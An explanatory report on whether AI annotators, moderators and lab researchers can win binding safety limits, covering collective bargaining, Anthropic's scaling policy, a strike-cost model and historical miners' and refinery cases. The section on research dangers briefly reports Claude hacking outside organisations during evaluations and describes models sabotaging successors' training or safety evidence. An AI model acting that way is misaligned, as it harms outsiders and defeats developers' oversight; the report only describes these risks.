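# Whether organised AI workers can set binding safety limits

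## What would it mean for workers to set a binding safety limit?

A safety limit is a rule that forbids, conditions or delays work because the work is dangerous to the people who do it or to others. Unions have bargained for such rules in mines, hospitals and cockpits. The question of whether they could do the same in artificial intelligence is newer and concerns several different workforces. Annotators label, write or rate the data that companies use to train and test AI models, usually for an outside supplier (a vendor) or through an online platform. Content moderators review violent, sexual or other harmful material to keep it off a platform or to train filters that block it. Lab staff are the researchers, engineers and others employed directly by a developer of the most advanced models.

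People in all these groups have objected to parts of their work. An objection becomes a limit only if the company has to act on it, and ordinary labour relations practice shows fairly precisely how that can happen.

### From complaint to court order

A union is an organisation through which workers deal with their employer as a group. At a new workplace, it usually seeks recognition first, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or under an official order, that the union bargains for a defined group of workers called the bargaining unit. The union and the employer then negotiate terms for the whole group, a process called collective bargaining. If they succeed, they sign a written contract called a collective agreement, which commonly runs for a few years and which neither side can change alone during that time.

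Workers can back their demands in a negotiation with the threat of a strike, a joint refusal to work until the employer concedes something. A strike costs both sides money, so its force depends on which side can bear the losses longer. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a side is strong if it can make deadlock expensive for its opponent and can escape or bear its own losses. American unions typically give up the right to strike for the life of an agreement in exchange for arbitration, in which an outside person decides disputes and both sides promise in advance to accept the ruling.

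Suppose an agreement at a moderation vendor limits everyone to two hours of footage of killings per shift, and a supervisor assigns a third. The moderator complains, usually through a steward, a co-worker who handles disputes for the union. If the supervisor won't yield, the union files a written grievance that names the clause and the breach, and takes it through one or two higher levels of management under fixed deadlines. Most grievances end there, in a settlement or a withdrawal. If this one doesn't, the union may demand arbitration, though the individual moderator generally cannot. The union and the vendor pick an arbitrator, who hears witnesses, reads the clause and issues an award. The award might order the vendor to stop assigning the third hour, compensate the people who worked it, or reinstate a moderator fired for complaining.

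If the vendor ignores the award, the union can ask a court to enforce it. With narrow exceptions, American judges check only whether the arbitrator was interpreting the agreement, rather than rehear the dispute, and if so they order the vendor to comply. If the vendor defies the order, it risks penalties for contempt. British collective agreements usually can't be enforced in court.

An arbitrator has only the powers that the agreement grants, so workers cannot bring a case over a matter that no clause covers. Months can also pass between complaint and award, and the usual American rule is that employees carry out a disputed order first and file a grievance afterwards, with an exception for serious danger to their own health or safety. Compensation may be an acceptable remedy for an overlong shift, but an award made a year after the release of a dangerous model would repair very little of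 the harm.

### Four tests of "binding"

Companies call many things commitments. A limit binds a company, in the sense that matters to workers who want to rely on it, to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. It is a written obligation. "We will not" creates one. "We aim to" states a goal, and a promise at a staff meeting is hard to prove two years later.
2. Someone outside management can enforce it, such as an arbitrator, a court or a regulator. Where the executives who made a promise also rule on whether they have kept it, the promise is worth about as much as their present intentions.
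3. A breach brings a remedy that costs the company something: money, a halted project, a reversed decision.
4. The limit stays in force when it becomes expensive.

The last is the hardest to check in advance, because most limits are easy for a company to keep on the day it adopts them. The cap on violent footage easily meets the first three. It meets the fourth reasonably well while the agreement runs, since the vendor cannot amend the cap without the union's consent. But even a good clause like this one is binding only to a degree, because the cap is open to negotiation again when the agreement expires, and the vendor's client can always move the work to a cheaper supplier.

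### A company policy put to the tests

The best-known safety limits in AI are those that developers wrote for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is a useful case because it is unusually detailed and because Anthropic changed its central promise in February 2026.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's outside analysis of the rewritten policy, describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this commitment, with refinements. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could supply at once, the company would first try interim measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from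 use or, where the risk was theft, delete the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained system. For any model still in training with comparable or greater capabilities, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until the required security was in place.

Even this had an exception. A footnote to the clause on amendments allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. When it later explained the rewrite, Anthropic described the old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, which the footnote shows was an overstatement.

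Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It replaces an earlier pause commitment that sounded unconditional with promises to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic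 most.

Anthropic has a serious reason for changing the policy. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", but it rewrote the policy because it thought the situation likely. Even if this reasoning is sound, whether the policy works as a limit is a separate question.

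The result on the first test is mixed. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and says the goals in its published safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". But elsewhere in the policy it plainly commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to not imposing contract terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Enforcement stays mostly inside Anthropic. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development. The one real check on them applies when the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic has described as external, must then both approve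 the report. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, who may publish criticism but cannot stop a training run. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but they cannot take the case to anyone outside the company for a ruling.

The policy also contains no penalty. If an investigation confirms an employee's report, Anthropic will take corrective action that it considers proportionate, and if the safety risk is material, it will tell the board and may tell the public. Embarrassment harms a company that recruits on its reputation, but outsiders can't set how severe that harm is.

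The policy is weakest on the fourth test. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. No employee, union or customer has to consent. Anthropic had published four more versions by July. With the first, in early April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its specific promises do not cover, which describes its thinking and does not commit it to pause.

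Anthropic may still restrain itself. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay is worth having, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the measures as voluntary and unilateral, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he called them first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until they are formalized, the people who imposed the delay can also end it.

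### Danger to whom?

Some safety limits protect the workers themselves. A moderator whose job is to watch footage of killings and child abuse may develop lasting psychological injuries, and a contract clause might cap her exposure, guarantee counselling or let her switch to other material. A breach is comparatively easy to prove because she knows what she has watched and the employer's logs will usually confirm it.

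Other limits concern what customers do with the finished product. An engineer may be safe at work while the model she improves helps an army select targets or a police force track protesters. The union campaign at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, is largely about military uses and so falls into this category. Misuse that no developer wants does too, such as a customer getting the model to help with a biological weapon. The people at risk are not party to the employment contract, and the evidence may be in a confidential sales agreement or on a government's servers.

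A limit may also apply to research, before there is any product to sell. Training a model can be dangerous if thieves could steal the weights, or if the system acts against its developer's intentions while staff are still testing it. In July 2026, according to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three outside organisations during evaluation runs. Anthropic's policy covers a slower version of the same danger, in which a model that staff rely on for research sabotages the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. A rule against this might forbid a training run until certain protections exist. Such a rule is difficult to write. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it is much less clear what an arbitrator would measure than when a limit is set in hours of footage.

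The categories sometimes overlap. A catastrophe that began in a lab would kill lab staff along with everyone else, so a researcher might argue that it is a workplace hazard. For most purposes, though, it is more useful to ask whether a rule protects people as lab workers or as members of the public.

### Routes to a limit

The most direct way for workers to set a binding safety limit is through a clause in a collective agreement. The clause puts the employer's obligation in writing and, if the agreement provides for arbitration, gives workers a way to enforce it. Workers first need union recognition, and then enough leverage to make the employer sign.

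A right to refuse, by contrast, lets an individual decline a dangerous or objectionable task without punishment, under a contract or a statute. A moderator who declines such a task is better off. An engineer who declines to work on a weapons project stays out of it, but her manager can give the task to a colleague and still deliver the weapon on schedule. The right therefore limits the company only when enough people use it together.

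A stop-work right goes further, because it lets a worker or union representative halt the task until the dispute is settled. Workers usually have to comply first and file a grievance later. Reversing that order suits dangers that no later award could undo. Employers resist it because they bear the cost of the delay, and they will want to know who may call a halt, on what evidence and for how long.

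Workers can also campaign for legislation. A statute can supply the enforcer and the penalty that a company policy lacks. It can also bind every developer in a jurisdiction, which answers the complaint about careless rivals within that jurisdiction. Company frameworks have already served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Even if workers win such a law, they do not set the limit alone, because legislators decide what goes in it and officials decide how hard to enforce it.

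Finally, workers can threaten to leave. Belfield uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, or escaping a bad situation, and voice, or changing it. A threat to resign uses the possibility of exit to gain voice, and it needs no recognition or contract. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Amodei claims that something similar works in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. However, he has a stake in this account, and the companies may not adopt the practice. Staff letters, such as the one against Google's Pentagon contract in 2018, are effective partly because companies fear that staff will leave.

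A threat to leave creates no written obligation unless the employer offers one in response. Its force also depends on the workers being scarce. Belfield attributed the successes of AI activism up to 2020 partly to high demand for a small supply of skilled people, and an employer who can replace those people, or do without them, has much less reason to listen. Workers lose this leverage once they leave.

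## Who builds AI systems, and whose absence would stop the work?

Most of the people who help build an AI model are easy to replace, so their threats to leave would put little pressure on a lab. A lab employs its own researchers and engineers, but it buys much of the human judgement in its training data from other companies, some of which buy it from their own suppliers.

### From the lab to the annotator

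Suppose a lab wants its model to give better medical answers. Its staff write instructions for the data they need and sign a contract with a vendor. The vendor may run an online platform where individuals register and claim tasks, or pass the job to an outsourcing firm with an office of annotators in a low-wage city. An annotator reads two of the model's answers and marks the better one, or writes the answer the model should have given. Reviewers at the vendor check a sample and deliver the batch. The lab then commonly trains a second system, the reward model, to predict the annotators' preferences, and uses its scores to adjust the main model on far more answers than people rated. Content moderation work often passes in a similar way from a platform to an outsourcing firm to a moderator.

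Annotators may not know which lab will use their work, and labs rarely know who did it. Platform workers are typically independent contractors who are paid by the task or the hour, with no guarantee of further work. Outsourcing firms more often hire employees on short contracts, and American labour law treats employees very differently from contractors.

Pay varies widely. Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, through the outsourcing firm Sama, took home at most about $2 an hour. Mercor, a vendor that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists, said in 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. Both figures are old for this industry, and Mercor's is self-reported. Labs don't routinely publish how many annotators they depend on, and one person can register on several platforms, so any total for the industry is a rough estimate.

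In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) uses "AI workers" to mean only researchers and engineers in corporate and academic labs. The term excludes people who do annotation, moderation and platform maintenance, often unseen labour performed in the gig economy and the global South. This narrow definition suits Reis's subject, influence over how companies design AI, but it leaves out the people whose health the work most plainly endangers.

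### Inside the lab

Researchers decide what to try and how to train the next model. Engineers keep thousands of chips working together and maintain the software customers use to reach the finished system. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. If they went on strike, the tests would stop, but a lab in a hurry could release the model without those tests. Their absence would delay a release only where a rule requires their approval first.

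The best recent figures for a single lab come from Anthropic's filing to go public. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Personnel cost the company $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, or just under $600,000 per person when divided by the September headcount. This crude estimate is probably low because Anthropic had fewer staff earlier in the year, and it includes share awards as well as salaries.

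A few people earn far more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for the most sought-after researchers drove their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

A lab also relies on people in its buildings who work for other companies. In September 2026, security officers at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies authorised a strike against the agencies that employ them, after months of negotiation over pay, healthcare and training. Their union said there were roughly 14,000 officers, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The week before, one agency had warned of a walkout, though the union denied threatening one, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work remotely for two days. Guards may be able to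 empty a lab's offices without stopping its research, since much of the work can presumably continue from home.

### What a stoppage costs

A simple formula makes these differences easier to compare:

loss from a stoppage = c × min(d, r)

Here c is what the stoppage costs the employer each day, d is the number of days the workers can hold out, and r is the number of days the employer needs to replace them. The loss lasts for min(d, r) days, the smaller of the two numbers, because it ends when the workers give in or when replacements take over, whichever happens first. The employer concedes when the loss exceeds the cost of the limit the workers want.

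All the values in this table are invented.

| Who stops work | c, per day | d | r | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | $0.2 million | 10 days | 5 days | $1 million |
| Researchers | $20 million | 30 days | 180 days | $600 million |
| Researchers, with faster replacement | $20 million | 30 days | 20 days | $400 million |

The researchers in the second row can do six hundred times as much damage as the annotators. Suppose they strike to demand a 90-day delay before the lab trains its next model, and each day of delay costs the lab the same $20 million. The delay would cost $1.8 billion, three times as much as the strike, so a lab that considered only these costs would wait for the strike to end rather than agree to the delay.

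Making the researchers' work more valuable wouldn't help them win a longer delay, because each day of delay would still cost the employer as much as each day of a strike. They can win a delay only if it is shorter than both the time they can hold out and the time the employer needs to replace them. Researchers who can hold out for 30 days, and can't be replaced sooner, can win a delay of less than 30 days, whether their work is worth $2 million a day or $200 million. To win 90 days, they need savings or a strike fund that would last longer than 90 days, and an employer that couldn't replace them in that time.

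They could still win limits that cost the lab less than $600 million. An outside review before each release or the refusal of a single military contract might qualify. The annotators' $1 million could cover counselling, or a tighter cap on violent footage, at a vendor of modest size. Workers with little leverage can therefore win inexpensive protections for themselves. However, the vendor employs the annotators, and although it can shorten their shifts, it can't control what the lab does with the model. To restrain the lab, annotators would have to interrupt its supply of data for long enough to hurt it.

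The invented $20 million is at least within the range of real spending. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about $49 million a day. Some of that capacity serves paying customers and would continue to earn money during a researchers' strike. If the strike idled two-fifths of the capacity, the lab would waste roughly $20 million a day, less the wages it saved.

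The formula does not account for publicity. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One researcher's absence from a staff of thousands costs the company almost nothing per day, but his public accusations could lose it customers, recruits or political support. Nobody has put a figure on that loss.

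It also assumes the loss ends with the strike, but some strikers may never come back. Suppose one in ten of the hypothetical researchers quits after 30 days, the daily loss falls in proportion, and the lab needs another 180 days to replace them. That adds $2 million × 180, or $360 million, and brings the total to $960 million. This is still not enough for the 90-day delay, but it leaves out the effect of any work the departing researchers do for a competitor.

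Several other simplifications matter. The daily loss may rise if a rival releases a better model during the strike. The employer may misjudge how long the workers will last. It may also refuse a demand that would cost it little, because it fears that conceding would invite more demands. The formula also assumes that everybody stops work together, which is usually the hardest part to arrange.

### Why annotators are easier to replace

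Belfield thought technology workers gained leverage in 2020 partly because their companies' services needed constant upkeep, which an employer can't stockpile. But a lab can store annotators' ratings and train on them again months later, so a week without new ones may delay very little. The lab can also change suppliers if annotators at one vendor strike. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, then one of the largest vendors, and OpenAI confirmed within days that it was phasing out its work with Scale.

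Specialist annotators are in a better position than generalists. Almost any fluent reader can learn to choose the more polite of two answers, but few people can find the error in a proof at the edge of current mathematics. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 annotators as it cut back general roles, and said it would expand its specialist team tenfold. For specialists, r may be weeks or months rather than days. But many of them treat annotation as a sideline, have never met their co-workers and can simply log off if they dislike a task, so a collective refusal is hard to organise even though each of them can easily refuse alone. Their advantage also lasts only as long as the lab needs their subject.

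Labs have found ways to use fewer human ratings. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful. In that first version, people still rated answers for helpfulness. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is examples generated by another model, and in mathematics and programming, software can often check answers without a human rater. People still have to write the principles, choose the problems and notice when the automatic grader rewards nonsense, but this work needs fewer people, and some of them are lab staff.

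General annotators therefore belong near the bottom of the table, even if the true numbers differ a good deal from the invented ones. Specialists belong somewhere above them, but it is hard to say how far without figures on how quickly vendors fill specialist roles.

### How scarce are the researchers?

The evidence for researchers' leverage was strong in 2020, when Belfield assessed it against five conditions from labour economics and found four favourable. Big technology companies' products needed upkeep, and because the companies sold to the public, they feared bad publicity. A lab could not keep running with only a few staff. Specialists were so scarce that people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI workers also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of those in AI said they had left a company over products they thought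 might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers generally. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, was unfavourable because few AI workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that restricted what they could say even after leaving.

Belfield was cautious about how long this would last. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, too wide a range to estimate r with confidence. He expected universities to produce many more graduates, which would weaken the workers unless demand grew as quickly. He also wondered whether a larger community, whose members hadn't all attended the same small conferences, would be as united.

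The best AI researchers remain in extraordinarily short supply, according to Curi of Axios, who describes a small group with unusual influence over company policy. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. But scarcity does not protect any particular employee from dismissal. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

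A company that can hire as fast as Anthropic depends less on its ordinary engineers than the pay of its stars suggests. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic grew by about 4,360 people, or roughly 200 a month net of departures. At that rate it would need about five months to hire a thousand replacements, which is close to the 180 days in the table. The comparison is loose, because the new staff filled all sorts of roles, a lab might recruit badly during a strike, and new hires take time to become useful.

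Real researchers might be able to hold out for longer than the 30 days assumed for the invented ones. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, and that holders could already exercise about half of them by value. In April, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, could sell shares in an offer worth about $4.66 billion. People who took a large share of that money could live without wages for years. The totals don't show who those people are, and at least four-fifths of the September workforce had joined since the end of 2024, probably too late for the cheapest options.

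Shares also give staff reasons not to strike. Employees who quit usually forfeit awards they haven't yet earned, and sale restrictions mean that many can sell only part of their holdings at first. A stoppage that frightened investors would also reduce the value of the strikers' own holdings. A one per cent fall in the share price would have taken about $1 billion off the value of those options.

### What happens when AI does the research

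In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), the journalist Lovely argued that researchers at leading labs are irreplaceable for now but are working to make themselves obsolete. Once AI systems can do AI research and development without people, a lab will be able to buy chips instead of hiring its most expensive staff, and r in the formula will collapse. Lovely noted growing talk that this could happen within the year, but he expected it to take longer. He thought workers had a lot of influence over whether a lab signs a Pentagon contract, but doubted that they could turn their employers away from automation itself. The invented numbers give the same result, since a company loses less by giving up a contract than by giving up its central ambition.

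Anthropic's own figures support part of his case. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company has strong reason to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets its core business plan as having AI improve AI, and its expectation as losing to its rivals if it fails.

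These numbers come from a document written to sell shares, and they measure code. Research also involves choosing the question, designing the experiment and judging whether to believe the result, so a forty-five-fold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in progress. Hiring is also evidence against imminent replacement. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold over much the same period, and Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings* reports that OpenAI had over 800 vacancies in late November 2026. Its account of what OpenAI wants from applicants stresses independent problem-solving and responsibility for a whole product. Not all those jobs are in research, and a company may hire heavily until it no longer needs to. Still, a lab that expected to do without people within a few months would have little reason to recruit on this scale.

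For a time, automation could even give staff more leverage. An engineer who directs 45 times as much code interrupts far more work when she walks out, so c rises. That leverage lasts only while nobody else can take over her share. If the same tools let a manager and a few loyal colleagues supervise everything, the lab has the skeleton crew that Belfield thought impossible in 2020, and a strike by most of the staff may do it very little harm.

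The decline in leverage could also be hard to see coming. With d at 30 days, r can fall from 180 to 30 without reducing the loss. Below 30, each day cut from r reduces the loss by $20 million. Workers who can hold out for 120 days would notice sooner, because their leverage starts to shrink once r drops below 120. These workers could have won the 90-day delay, but they lose that ability when r reaches 90, well before anyone loses the power to win a cheap concession. A lab may therefore still give way to its researchers over a contract when they can no longer make it slow training.

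Some workers have considered a stoppage that would be harder to wait out. Members of the new union at Google DeepMind in Britain told the Guardian, in a report that Lovely quotes, that they might hold "research strikes". Staff would avoid work likely to improve core products significantly but continue with minor updates so that managers didn't notice. Strikers who remain on the payroll can last much longer, so d rises, but the daily cost falls because existing products continue to run. An employer that doesn't know about a strike also has no reason to concede anything to end it.

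Lovely advises AI workers to think carefully about how to use their leverage while they have it. Timing matters because workers need far more power to stop production when they negotiate a limit than when they enforce one. If researchers won a clause backed by arbitration while r in the formula was still 180 days, the clause would bind the lab for the life of the agreement, even if r then fell to 20. They would have to negotiate the renewal at that lower value.

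## How have unions limited dangers to their own members?

Since 1946, American coal miners have had a contract clause that lets their representatives clear a workplace they consider dangerous before the question of whether it is dangerous has been settled. A national strike closed the soft-coal mines that spring, and on 21 May President Truman ordered the government to take them over. Eight days later Julius Krug, the interior secretary, signed the first agreement containing the clause with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers.

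### Coal: the power to clear a mine

The Krug-Lewis agreement, reprinted in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, required the federal Bureau of Mines to write a safety code within thirty days. Krug, as administrator of the mines, would put the code into effect and could replace a manager who broke it. At each mine, the local union would choose a safety committee with the right to inspect. If the committee believed that miners were in immediate danger and recommended removing them, the manager had to comply. The committee would lose this power if Krug decided that it was being misused.

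The miners could demand so much because the country depended on coal. When they struck again in November 1946, the government cut passenger service on coal-burning trains by a quarter, and by one estimate a long stoppage would have put 25 million people out of work. The government also fought the strike in court, and the union was fined $3.5 million for contempt. The Supreme Court cut the fine to $700,000 in March 1947 on condition that the union withdraw its notice ending the agreement.

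By then mines were widely violating the safety code. Lewis released figures from the director of the Bureau of Mines showing that federal inspectors had found 46,521 violations in 1,723 inspections since the previous July. Only two mines complied fully. On 25 March 1947 a dust explosion at a mine in Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 of its 142 workers. A year earlier, local union officials had written to the governor begging him to save their lives, and three of the four who signed the letter died in the explosion.

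Krug had the authority to act on the violations at Centralia. According to Lewis's testimony to Congress in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*, Krug's defence was that no inspector had reported imminent danger. The miners' own committee didn't need to wait for an inspector, but people who work in explosive dust every day may find it hard to tell when the danger has become immediate.

Lewis responded by invoking a clause that let the union declare memorial periods. He called a six-day stoppage for the dead, during which Krug closed 518 mines that employed 102,000 people. Each mine could reopen only if its safety committee and manager both certified it or a federal inspector approved it. The Russell Sage Foundation describes the committees as naturally reluctant to decide such a technical question, while critics in Washington accused the union of prolonging the shutdown. Production was about normal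 again by mid-April.

The government returned the mines to their owners that summer. The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Code of 1946-47* describes compliance with the code after that as strictly voluntary. This was true under federal law, but the union won safety terms again in its 1947 contract. The Bureau of Mines' *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61* records that wage agreements from 1952 onwards incorporated a revised version of the code. Owners who signed a union contract therefore had safety obligations that other owners did not.

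Congress passed a compromise law in July 1952, seven months after an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine killed 119 men, as *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* recounts. The law was aimed at major disasters and, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report No. 91-563*, left the other 90 per cent of accidents that killed or injured miners to state law and the code. In 1968, 311 miners died.

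Many more miners were dying slowly from black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. In February 1969 miners in West Virginia walked out over it without their national leaders' approval, and the strike soon spread to about 40,000 people. They returned after roughly three weeks, when the governor signed a law to compensate the sick. The strikers mainly wanted compensation rather than less dust, but they added to the pressure on Congress after an explosion at Farmington killed 78 miners in November 1968. The federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of December 1969 limited the dust in mine air and let inspectors order miners out of imminent danger. The text published by MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, defines imminent danger as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone could correct it.

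The share of long-serving miners with black lung fell from about a third in the early 1970s to about one in twenty by the late 1990s, then rose again, most sharply in central Appalachia. The early fall is consistent with a dust limit working, though changes in mining methods and the workforce may also have contributed.

The miners' union kept its own power to stop work alongside that of the inspectors. Its 2011 contract, reproduced by Open Casebook, still required the employer to remove miners immediately when the union's safety committee recommended it. An employer who thought the committee had acted arbitrarily could go to arbitration to have members removed from it, but had to remove the miners first.

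### Do unionised mines have fewer deaths?

The best evidence comes from *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013), which compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, with a main sample of 2,635 mines. It used a statistical model suited to counts of uncommon events and adjusted for factors including hours worked, mine size, age, productivity, district, past injuries and past safety penalties.

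| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35% more |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

Union mines have fewer deaths but report more minor injuries, such as strained backs, which unions are unlikely to cause. Morantz's explanation is that miners without a union report fewer of their minor injuries, perhaps because they fear reprisals, while a death is almost impossible to hide. The gap between union and non-union mines changes across types of injury in the order this explanation predicts, so deaths and traumatic injuries are the better measures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in deaths is wide, from 29 to 83 per cent. For traumatic injuries it is 14 to 32 per cent.

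Miners did not join unions at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Union miners were older on average, and Morantz had no data on age or pay at each mine. One check would be to follow mines that gained or lost a union, but only about 6 per cent did, and at least half of those went through a major disruption around the same time. Most earlier researchers thought that more dangerous mines were more likely to unionise. If they were right, her figures understate the benefit.

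Studies of the 1970s mostly found no benefit, or found more reported injuries at union mines. Poor reporting may explain part of that, but Morantz also suspects the benefit was new. In her data, the difference in traumatic injuries was small and statistically uncertain until 1998, but afterwards union mines had about a third fewer. She suggests that the union may have needed decades to learn how to use the federal inspection system. The benefit also appeared mainly in larger mines, where a union can more easily staff a committee and accompany inspectors. This fits the idea that committees matter, but the study measures whether a mine had a union, so it cannot separate the effect of the committee's power to clear a mine from that of everything else a union does.

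Coal mining may also be unusual. Morantz notes that most studies of other industries, including construction and manufacturing, found no statistically significant reduction in accidents in unionised workplaces.

### Oil: a strike that did not stop the refineries

The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers sought a comparable say over safety in refineries, where they had much less power to halt production. In bargaining that began in late 1972, they demanded committees of workers and managers that could make binding decisions about plant safety. They also wanted medical examinations and inspections by outside experts at the companies' expense, according to Gibson (2014), in *They Reach an Audience We Do Not*. Most of the large oil companies disliked the idea but settled to avoid a strike.

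Shell refused, arguing that it was legally responsible for its employees' safety and that "this responsibility cannot be shared" (quoted in Weisberg and Erlandson, 1973, *Our Lives Are at Stake*). A company that is responsible for accidents does have a reason to want the final decision, but the companies that had accepted the committees were responsible too.

More than 4,000 Shell workers at five refineries and three chemical plants walked out in late January 1973. Shell had automated most of its American plants, and production continued at all of them. In the earlier formula, c was close to zero, so the strikers could gain little by holding out longer. They tried to raise the cost through a consumer boycott, which eleven environmental organisations soon backed. Shell's American sales had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent by April, according to the historian Erik Loomis in Lawyers, Guns & Money's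 *This Day in Labor History* (2016).

Weisberg and Erlandson, who give a union local's account, nevertheless claim that Shell lost no profits. They also report that other oil companies bought Shell's gasoline. This could at least partly reconcile the two accounts, because drivers who refused to buy from Shell stations could still have bought Shell's fuel from a competitor. Meanwhile, the union was paying strike benefits that it could not afford for long. The strike ended in early June, after a Texas local negotiated its own settlement.

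Shell accepted the committees but did not have to follow their recommendations or pay for outside inspections. An arbitrator might have been able to order Shell to hold a committee meeting under such a clause, but not to follow the committee's advice. Gibson judges Shell's committees significantly less powerful than those the union had won at other refiners by only threatening to strike.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the settlement made Shell's plants safer. Loomis reports that almost all the union's later contracts had much stronger health and safety clauses. The committees also became common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists them among the most frequent safety subjects in 744 private-sector agreements that expired between 1997 and 2007, though its count includes committees that can only advise.

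### Sweden: a stop-work right in statute

Swedish law has given workers a right to stop dangerous work since the 1970s, so they do not have to strike for one. At workplaces with a collective agreement, the union normally appoints a safety representative from among the employees. She may halt work that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. She first asks the employer to remove the danger. If the employer doesn't do so immediately, she can stop the work until an inspector from the authority rules.

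These rules settle the questions that employers usually raise about a stop-work right. The statute also frees the representative from liability for any losses that a stop causes (text reproduced by Pappers, 2024). Without that protection, a single mistaken stop at a large plant could bankrupt her.

She can also stop a person from working alone where safety requires it, or stop work that violates an official prohibition. Her power covers agency workers in the employer's operations, so a company cannot avoid it by using them. It would not cover annotators at a separate vendor, because they work outside the lab's own operations.

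Content moderators would have difficulty meeting the requirement of immediate danger, because the psychological harm from violent footage usually builds up over months. For slower dangers, a Swedish representative can ask the employer to act and then turn to the authority. According to a guide by LO, the country's main blue-collar union confederation, the authority must then inspect promptly and may reject the request, order changes or prohibit the work. It can attach a financial penalty to an order or prohibition. The work continues while the employer and the authority consider the request.

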